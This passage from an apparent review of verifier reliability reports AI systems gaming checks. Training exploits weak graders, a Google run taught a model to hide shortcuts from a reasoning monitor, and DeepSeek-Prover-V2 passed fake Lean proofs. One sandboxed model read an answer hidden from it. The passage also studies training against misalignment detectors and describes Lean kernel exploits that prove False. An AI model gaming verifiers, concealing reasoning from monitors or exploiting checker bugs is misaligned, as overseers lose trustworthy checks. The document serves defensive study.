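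| AI judge fooled by stock openings | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| Weak unit tests from MBPP | Reward inflated by about 8 points, accuracy on new tasks unaffected |

Egashira and colleagues planted the "python" and "Certainly" errors in their experiments. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the chance of a reward and how often the model already used it before training. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. The MBPP tests were also weak, but the share of wrong programs that passed them didn't grow over 800 training steps. So f alone doesn't determine whether training will exploit the verifier.

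Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although t − f was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, and one possible explanation is that the model's earlier training data included the benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so the general pattern may not hold for other models.

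Few studies have directly measured how error rates change during training. In one run that rewarded the model for matching its own most common answer, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

Occasional access to a reliable verifier helps only partly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a trusted check at every tenth step turned a lasting plateau into a delay. The check had to run at every second step to prevent the worst collapses, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

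### A verifier that training did not visibly exploit

Some verifiers leave the generator very little to exploit. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refute false mathematical statements, each made by dropping a condition from a true theorem. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and the number 2 refutes it. A separate Python program for each statement checks that a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

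Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 30% to about 50%. One of the researchers then examined 177 of the checking programs' verdicts on outputs from the trained models. The programs had accepted 101 outputs, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. The researcher found no reward hacking and traced none of the four disputed verdicts to a faulty checking program.

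Unlike the digit checker, this verifier tests nearly everything that makes an answer right. But the audit covered only 101 acceptances, and the two errors it found are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6% among accepted answers. The sample also mixed outputs from several training methods, so it can't show whether the error rate changed during training.

The same study found that fine-tuning on verified counterexamples alone lowered the model's rate of recognising true theorems from 27% to zero, because the statement in every training example was treated as false. The verifier was not designed to check for this harm. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward then raised the rate to about 65%. With partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, the rate reached only 34%, although both versions of the model found counterexamples about equally well.

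### Google's accidental penalty

A monitor that looks for signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning is also a verifier, and training can weaken it in the same way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The run did not produce Argon or any other released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

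During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned, which a monitor relying on such mentions would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that penalising the reasoning made the model stop discussing them in the other run. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

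### Discarding a model or training it to pass

Developers can also test a whole trained model instead of a single output. For example, they might use a detector for misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals they didn't intend. If a model fails, they can train it until it passes, or discard it and train another. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that discarding it is much safer.

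In MacDermott's example, developers have a list of training ideas, and a model trained with a random one has a 10% chance of being aligned. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developers discard models that fail and retry until one passes, the chance is still 50%, because they are sampling at random from the models that pass.

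Now suppose a tiny change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass. Training against the detector will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%. The Bayes' rule calculation fails here because it uses pass rates from models that weren't trained against the detector.

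The 50% figure also assumes that each attempt has a known and independent 10% chance of success. But the developers don't know how good their ideas are, and each failure is evidence that the ideas are bad. Suppose it's equally likely that 20% of models trained with their ideas are aligned or that none are. The average chance of success is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the following results.

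| Models discarded so far | Chance that the ideas can work | Chance that the next model is aligned if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 34% |
| 10 | 12% | 19% |
| 20 | 2% | 3% |

If none of the ideas can work, a misaligned model will still pass eventually. Developers who always retry until a model passes end up with an aligned one only about 35% of the time. They should therefore set a limit on retries in advance and treat a long run of failures as evidence against their whole approach.

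### When training against the detector can win

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes the same point about failures and also disputes the general rule. It starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training on the detector can change both the odds that a model is aligned before the check and the ratio that updates them. In MacDermott's example, the odds before are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has even odds, or a 50% chance, of being aligned. If training on the detector made it useless, the ratio would fall to 1. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, developers would still do better than with discard-and-retry, and without discarding any models. The reply suggests that this is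 most plausible early in training, before a model's values have settled and it is capable enough to fake a pass.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on imperfect proxies for good behaviour can help produce it, and cites the fairly good behaviour of current language models. The disagreement is over whether training first leads to a real improvement or to a way round the detector. In Google's run and the digit task, it mostly led to a way round the detector. Neither case involved a model's underlying goals, so they don't settle the question for alignment.

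MacDermott accepts that a weak detector is of little use either way. If 1% of models are aligned and the detector passes them only twice as often as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several detectors would help more if their mistakes were unrelated. Two such detectors, each as good as the one in the main example, would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

### Keeping a verifier out of training

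Developers can apply the same idea to ordinary outputs by keeping a second verifier out of training. They can use it to notice when the training reward rises but real performance doesn't, and to check the finished generator's outputs before release.

In the example of the 1,000 programs, one accepted program in six was wrong after training. If a second, held-out verifier accepts every right program and 5% of the wrong ones that passed the first tests, the share of wrong programs among those released falls from 17% to 1%. If it misses the same mistakes as the first tests, it accepts all the wrong programs and the share stays at 17%. To find out which is true, developers have to measure the second verifier's f on the trained generator's outputs, because the first tests have already filtered out the easy mistakes.

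A different verifier can still share many of the same blind spots. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled a stronger "gold" judge. One of these models reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. A hardened verifier may also have blind spots. In another study, training judges to reject the meaningless tokens that had fooled them prevented the earlier collapses, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the hardened judges 9–31% of the time.

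A held-out verifier also becomes less effective as developers use it to make decisions. The N × f limit applies to whole models too, so testing up to 20 versions and releasing the first that passes can multiply the risk of a bad release by up to 20. If developers also use the verifier's scores to choose the next training method, information about the verifier leaks to the generator, though more slowly than in direct training. MacDermott acknowledges that ordinary validation works partly like this, but argues that overfitting is much less of a problem in practice than with direct training.

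As with hidden tests, developers can limit the leak by using one held-out verifier to compare training methods and reserving another for the release decision. If the reserved verifier rejects a generator and developers use the reasons for the rejection to repair it, they have to replace that verifier.

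## How trustworthy are proof checkers facing AI-written proofs?

If a verifier is sound, no amount of sampling, feedback or training can get a bad candidate past it. Proof checkers come closest to this in practice, but like other programs they have bugs, and a capable generator may find them. AI systems for mathematics use Lean more often than any other proof assistant. In July and August 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean accept proofs of false statements.

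### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes any such pair and returns (b, a). Lean checks that (b, a) has the type "B and A", and would reject a function that returned (a, b), which has the type "A and B".

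Proofs of serious theorems are far too long to write this way, so Lean divides the work:

1. A person or an AI model writes a script of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction".
2. Lean runs the tactics, which are themselves programs, and they build the full expression.
3. The kernel, a much smaller program, checks that the expression has the type the theorem requires.

A faulty tactic usually does no harm, because the kernel rejects the invalid proofs it builds. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 describe a bug that made the automatic tactic grind treat two ways of writing the same value as different values. In one case, grind built an invalid proof from this mistake, and the kernel rejected it. The same protection applies when an AI model chooses the tactics.

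The trusted base includes Lean's kernel, which has thousands of lines of code, compared with 300 for the MetaMath checker. It also includes Lean's three standard axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The kernel relies on Lean's runtime to manage memory and on the GMP library to calculate with large numbers, so users have to trust both, along with the operating system and the hardware. According to Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.1, GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can, in rare cases, cause Lean to produce incorrect results, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2.

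Lean's compiler becomes part of the trusted base when a proof uses native_decide, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds the result as an extra axiom. People who run a program they have proved correct also have to trust the compiler, since a compiler bug could make the running program differ from the one in the proof. A talk by the Lean developers gives the example of SampCert, a privacy library that Amazon uses. SampCert has its own tool for turning the verified code into a usable program, so its users have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

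### Proofs that nobody could read

The checker matters more now that AI models write proofs too long for people to review. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading those lines at one per second without a break would take five months.

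A month later, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same approach to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

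The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. This testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them up to a stated limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish that 239 of these test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

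These proofs are about the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But they rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If a real machine behaves differently from the model, a program with a valid proof could still crash.

For comparison, verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proofs for the 123 libraries are 900 times as long, but length is a poor measure of achievement, since an AI model may write proofs less concisely than an expert. The seL4 team also proved more about its code, showing that it does what a detailed specification requires. A library that never crashes but returns wrong answers would satisfy the properties Claude proved.

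### The Collatz "disproof"

Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. If the kernel accepts a proof of False, it will also accept proofs of every other statement, including 0 = 1, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug of this kind, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file. Tactics are metaprograms, so anyone who submits a proof script can submit one. The developers considered the bug minor because such a malicious metaprogram could already get a bad proof accepted by more direct means.

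The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

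*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem published by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

The bug involved definitions of new data types, which can include a parameter that none of the type's fields use. When one type contains another, the kernel first translates the definition into a simpler one. That translation dropped the unused parameters, so the kernel never checked that the expressions supplied for them made sense. Lean's front end would have caught a bad expression there, but a metaprogram can pass a definition directly to the kernel.

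Nanoda did check those expressions, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a value, nanoda didn't verify that the expression named the right type. The disproof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the place Lean's kernel didn't check, so both kernels accepted the file. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only an outdated version of nanoda accepted the file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

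The notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) warn that the kernel bug also worked against comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the bug to prove that 0 = 1 with the kernel's strictest checking switched on. Brossard also quotes de Moura's reaction: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura explained that AI models are very good at exploiting such bugs.

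### Three more routes to False

Lean's developers then looked for related problems and fixed several more in version 4.33.0, on 10 August. Meanwhile, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three further ways to prove False. Version 4.33.1 fixed these on 21 August, and Lean's September notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 explain what had gone wrong.

One bug came from a time-saving shortcut in the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test sometimes misses equalities. For example, it may find that x equals y and that y equals z, but not that x equals z when it compares them directly. The kernel stored equal expressions in groups, so once it had made the first two comparisons, it treated x and z as equal too. Its answer about x and z therefore depended on the order of its earlier comparisons. In a specially built file, this inconsistency made it possible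 to create an induction rule that didn't match its stated type, and to derive False from it.

Another bug in Lean's kernel allowed data to be extracted from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If a number could be extracted from a proof, then one proof containing 0 and another containing 1 would count as equal, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore blocks this extraction. But when it couldn't determine whether something was a proof, it assumed that it wasn't and allowed the extraction. Nanoda had the same bug.

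The third route went through the runtime and required no flaw in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so a file that created billions of references could overflow it. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the overflow could make the runtime free an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use the resulting memory corruption to prove False.

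All three bugs required input built deliberately to trigger them, and the same seems to be true of the Collatz bug. According to Brossard, that exploit also needed two expressions with the same hash, a short numerical fingerprint that normally differs between expressions. A mathematician writing an ordinary proof would be extremely unlikely to produce such a file.

### Cheaper ways to fake a proof

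AI models have also got false proofs accepted without finding a bug in the kernel. An unfinished Lean proof contains a placeholder called `sorry`, which normally triggers a warning that the proof is incomplete. Before Lean version 4.20.0, a tactic called `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that might help, sometimes inserted the placeholder without triggering the warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports this fault in at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs.

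Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found more fake proofs by checking which axioms each proof used. An unfinished proof depends on an axiom called `sorryAx` even if the word `sorry` does not appear in its text. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 problems from university mathematics competitions and counted the fake proofs that had passed the usual checks.

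| Attempts per problem | Fakes from ordinary sampling | Fakes from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

More attempts produced more fake proofs, as expected when a verifier sometimes accepts invalid ones. Tree search, which uses the compiler's results to choose where to search next, also produced more of them than independent sampling did. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute this difference to the search method. The model had probably learned the trick in training, since its reward depended on getting proofs accepted.

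Native_decide can also let false proofs through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug affected a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested part starts at an extremely high position, the function should return an empty text, and the kernel could prove that it does. The compiled version returned the whole text instead. Native_decide accepted this wrong result as fact, which contradicted the kernel's own calculation, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction in a few lines. The developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

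A list of the axioms each proof used would have exposed both of these tricks, but such a list can also mislead. In an earlier exploit, a metaprogram gave the kernel a malformed number that was neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. The contradiction again "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's report listed only a standard axiom. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) cites a May 2026 report on attacks that got false axioms past Lean's auditing commands.

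### What each defence catches

Auditing the axioms is the easiest defence. It catches hidden placeholders and uses of native_decide, but not a bug in the kernel itself, such as the one behind Brossard's proof that 0 = 1, which depended on no axioms.

Comparator guards against metaprograms that tamper with Lean. It runs the submitted script in isolation, exports the resulting proof as plain data, and gives that data to a fresh copy of the kernel. It also checks that the proof proves the requested theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Running the kernel separately stops exploits like Hulin's, which work only if the malicious code shares a process with the kernel, but not exploits that survive in the exported data. The notes for version 4.33.0 list two bugs of the second kind, including the Collatz bug, and recommend running an independent kernel as well.

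Independent kernels help because a false proof has to get past all of them. Their record on the bugs from that summer is mixed:

| Bug in Lean's kernel or runtime | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked expressions in data types (Collatz) | Only an outdated version did |
| Inconsistent record of equal expressions | No |
| Data extracted from proofs | Yes |
| Overflowing reference counter | No, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

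A second kernel protects less against a generator that looks for exploits than against random errors, because the generator can combine a bug in one kernel with a bug in the other, as the Collatz file did. If each kernel accepted one false proof in a million at random, and their errors were independent, a false proof would pass both once in a trillion attempts, but that calculation doesn't apply to a deliberate search. A second kernel still makes the search harder, provided that users keep both up to date. It helps less if its programmers copied the design of the first. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its treatment of data types is a translation of the official kernel's. But its developers hadn't copied everything, and Lean's developers believe it correctly blocked the extraction of data from proofs.

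A verified kernel would go further and rule out this whole class of mistake, because its developers would prove that it accepts only what Lean's logic allows. Lean4lean is meant to become such a kernel, but Broekhoff (2025) described that work as unfinished in January 2025. Even a finished proof would leave the compiler, the runtime and the hardware in the trusted base, so it wouldn't have prevented the overflowing counter. It would also have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, because Gödel showed that no consistent system this powerful can prove its own consistency.

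Designers can also restrict what the generator may submit. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) had language models propose designs for spacecraft controllers. In the main experiments, the model supplied only numbers, and a fixed template turned them into a Lean proof. Because the model couldn't submit a metaprogram or an oddly built data type, it had no way to deliver any of the exploits described here. In a separate experiment, a model with more freedom read an archived answer that its sandbox should have hidden. The answer still had to pass the proof check, but Jain and colleagues concluded that the generator needs to be isolated.

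This approach works when every proof has the same form. Research mathematics and general software need the full language, so designers there need comparator, several kernels and a strict list of axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend applying the strictest checks during training too, because they expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

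### Will the bugs run out?

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. DeMillo and Lipton think machine-checked proof can't provide the certainty its supporters promise. They argue that a checker is also software written by fallible people, and that there are so many machine-written proofs that most flaws are certain to go unnoticed. If one false result entered a shared library, anything could be proved from it.

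DeMillo and Lipton are mistaken to include the AI model's reasoning among the things a reader has to trust. As Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, a correct check settles whether a candidate is a proof, even if the generator was guessing. DeMillo and Lipton also blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the postmortem found two unrelated bugs. The bug that let data out of proofs would have been a better example of a shared blind spot, because both kernels had it.

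The greater danger comes from generators that search for whatever the checker will accept, either because someone told them to attack it or because training rewarded them for passing. Once such a generator finds an exploit, it can use it every time, however rarely the bug affects ordinary proofs. Volume alone is a smaller danger, because even a million ordinary proofs are unlikely to trigger a bug that requires matching hashes or billions of references.

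A small kernel should become more reliable as developers fix its bugs. According to de Moura's postmortem, the Collatz bug was an error in the program, not in Lean's logic. Developers can fix such errors without changing the logic, and each fix blocks every later attempt to exploit the same bug. The developers also added checks that go beyond the known bugs. For example, the kernel now checks the induction rules it generates for new data types and does not calculate with numbers larger than 128 MB.

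So far, however, there is little sign that the bugs are running out. The releases from 22 July to 21 August fixed eight soundness bugs. Strong AI models may simply have begun to search the program more thoroughly than anyone had before, in which case the rate should fall. But the models keep improving, and the developers keep changing the code, which can introduce new bugs. The inconsistent record of equal expressions, for instance, came from an attempt to make the kernel faster. A few months without new soundness bugs would be encouraging only if people had kept looking with the best available models.

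For now, Lean's kernel deserves a great deal of trust as a check on honest mistakes, but less as the only barrier against a capable model with an incentive to produce a false proof. A bug in a proof checker is easier to recover from than a bug in most other verifiers. After developers fix it, users can rerun every saved proof through the new kernel to find which results no longer pass, without hiring people to label anything. Rechecking can't undo actions a system has already taken based on a false proof, so a proof should pass several up-to-date kernels before it authorises an irreversible action.

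## Does passing the check mean the output does what was wanted?

A proof that passes every kernel still establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. Suppose developers want a program that sorts a list of numbers, but their specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. A sound verifier would accept a valid proof that the program meets the specification, even though the program is useless.

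The developers forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With that requirement added, every list has exactly one acceptable output, and the empty-list program fails.

### Four faulty specifications and an unguarded door

Specifications can go wrong in several ways, which the sorting example illustrates.

| Fault | What the specification requires | What passes |
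|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The output is in ascending order | The empty-list program, among many others |
| Vacuous | If the input has fewer than zero items, the output is sorted | Every program |
| Wrong | The output has the input's items in descending order | Only programs that sort the wrong way |
| Infeasible | The output is in ascending order and identical to the input | No program, because an unsorted input has no acceptable output |

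A good specification may also cover only part of a program. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. (Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged.)

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had the agent attack it. In 105 million runs on generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

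It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made this code request more memory than the machine had and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, which miscalculated the size of a memory block when a program requested an extremely large one. The runtime belongs to the trusted base, so no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled this bug out.

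### Verified programs with little to verify

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that a single verification rate combines: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the request.

They studied these questions using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers can attach postconditions, which are statements about a program's output that the verifier must prove. They reproduced a published system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny and a compiler translates them into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval problems passed the verifier. But 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would terminate. The example in the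 system's prompt had no postcondition either. It contained test cases, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification.

Only 1.9% of the verified programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate definition of the right answer. This figure understates how many postconditions were meaningful, because a programmer can also write the full requirement directly in the postcondition. The programs were mostly good, as 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the 99.1% verification rate added almost nothing to that evidence.

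Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. Of the fully verified programs, 11.5% of the 1,080 for MBPP problems failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of the 1,545 for a set of competition problems. Mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of these failures, but a weak specification can also let a verified program fail. In one example, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the output is at least zero, so returning 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

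A working program can have a weak specification too. Of 1,316 competition programs that were verified and passed their tests, only 535 also passed a fuller set of checks, which included running the specification on correct and incorrect outputs to see whether it distinguished them. Developers could use the other 781 programs as they are, but if they replaced the generator and relied on the same specifications, a worse program could pass verification.

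Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, measured more directly how often verified programs fail to match the request. Their system, VeriGen-C, turns a written request into a C program with a formal contract. It produced verified programs for 298 of 435 tasks. A further check, partly done by a language model, rejected 51 of the 298 because their contracts didn't match the request. In 17 of these, the contract contained only general conditions such as memory safety. The others contradicted the request or were too unclear to match with it. A human expert labelled all 298 programs without seeing the checker's decisions, and agreed with the checker on 290.

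Even the 247 accepted programs may have incomplete contracts. The check accepted a contract that covered only one branch of the request, such as the case where a search finds nothing.

### An audit of specifications that people wrote

These specifications came from language models, but people make similar mistakes. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with a human-written specification in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents check it for problems. The audit reported 80 of the specifications as faulty, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier automated test had flagged only 18.

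Forty-eight of the faults came from how people had written the logic in Lean. The most common fault, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require that the list is non-empty and the output is its largest number. An empty list then has no acceptable output, so no program can meet the specification. In another 21 specifications, people had misinterpreted the English description.

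A faulty specification often didn't prevent a proof. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, and GPT-5.4 did so against 33.

CLEVER also asks models to write their own specifications. A model passes if it can prove that its specification and the reference accept exactly the same programs. Claude passed two entries because no program could satisfy either specification, which made them trivially equivalent. Thirteen more entries had sound references but English descriptions that allowed other readings, and a model that chose another reading failed even though its specification was reasonable.

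### Locking, mutating and reading

The simplest remedy is to stop the generator from changing the specification. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program for a fixed Dafny specification. An automatic check confirms that every original requirement is still there and rejects commands that make Dafny assume something without proof. A second language model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term so that it is always true.

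The system verified programs for 127 of 200 easy and medium competition problems. When Breen and colleagues ran these programs on the competition's own tests, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications covered correctness but generally left out speed, and slow programs can be easier to verify. Dafny's translation into Python also slowed some of them down.

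Locking a specification doesn't help if the specification is weak. Mutation testing can reveal such weakness. A tool makes small changes to a verified program and checks each altered version, or mutant, against the same specification. If a mutant passes but gives a different output, the specification allows both behaviours. Researchers did this by hand to IronFleet, a verified distributed system. They disabled the code that prevents a request from running twice, and the system still passed verification.

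*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) turns such findings into certificates. It defines a specification as weak if some input has more than one acceptable output, and strong if every input has exactly one. A certificate of weakness contains a second program that meets the specification and an input on which its output differs from the original program's. In one case, the task was to count how many rungs to add to a ladder, but the specification required only a non-negative number. The tool replaced the whole program with "return 0". For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0.

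The tool certifies a specification as strong by having Dafny prove that two calls with the same input must give the same output. The proof may use only the specification, not the program's implementation.

Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and found 3,323 of the specifications weak. Many were weak on purpose, because the larger benchmark includes a weak specification for each problem. But when a file in that benchmark contained a single method and its specification was labelled strong, the label was wrong 70% of the time. Human labels in the smaller benchmark were much more accurate, with 20 mistakes in 218.

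A strong specification isn't necessarily correct. Requiring a sorting program to return the same numbers in descending order is a strong specification, but it's wrong if people wanted ascending order. A weak specification may also be exactly right, for instance when any of several shortest routes will do.

People therefore still have to read the specification. This can be much quicker than reading the proof: the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while Claude's proof runs to 13 million lines. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the statement that Lean checked, the theorem in the published paper and the achievement described in the announcement. Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, so a person has to confirm that the three match. The audit covers 18 reviews of ten results that OpenAI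 announced in August 2026. The reviews vary in depth, but they contain no outstanding confirmed mathematical error in a main result.

One review reported an error that didn't exist because the software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success. CLEVER also shows the limits of reading, because its specifications were short and people still got half of them wrong. A reader is more likely to notice a mistake after seeing which outputs the specification accepts and rejects, or after seeing a mutant that passes when it shouldn't.

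### Guarantees about the world

A sorting specification covers only inputs and outputs. Whether a drug dose harms a patient also depends on the patient's body, so a proof about harm needs a mathematical description of how the body responds.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building safety guarantees from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
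- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The AI system can remain opaque, as in the gates described earlier. The guarantee is relative to both the specification and the world model, so it doesn't cover a harm that either leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets the specification. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if ε is 0.1% and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

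They also suggest making the model conservative. It can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case. For example, a model for a delivery robot could allow pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The robot would then have to drive slowly near people, but its designers wouldn't need a theory of where people want to go.

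### Is the world model the hard part?

Critics argue that most of the difficulty lies in the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and quantum chemistry as well. He broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

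Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to reliably carry out complicated plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a harmful plan needs accurate predictions only along the route it takes, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every route.

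Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on a programme that funds this approach, objects that critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than its supporters make. Supporters aim for a measurable limit on the probability of harm, and that limit doesn't have to be zero.

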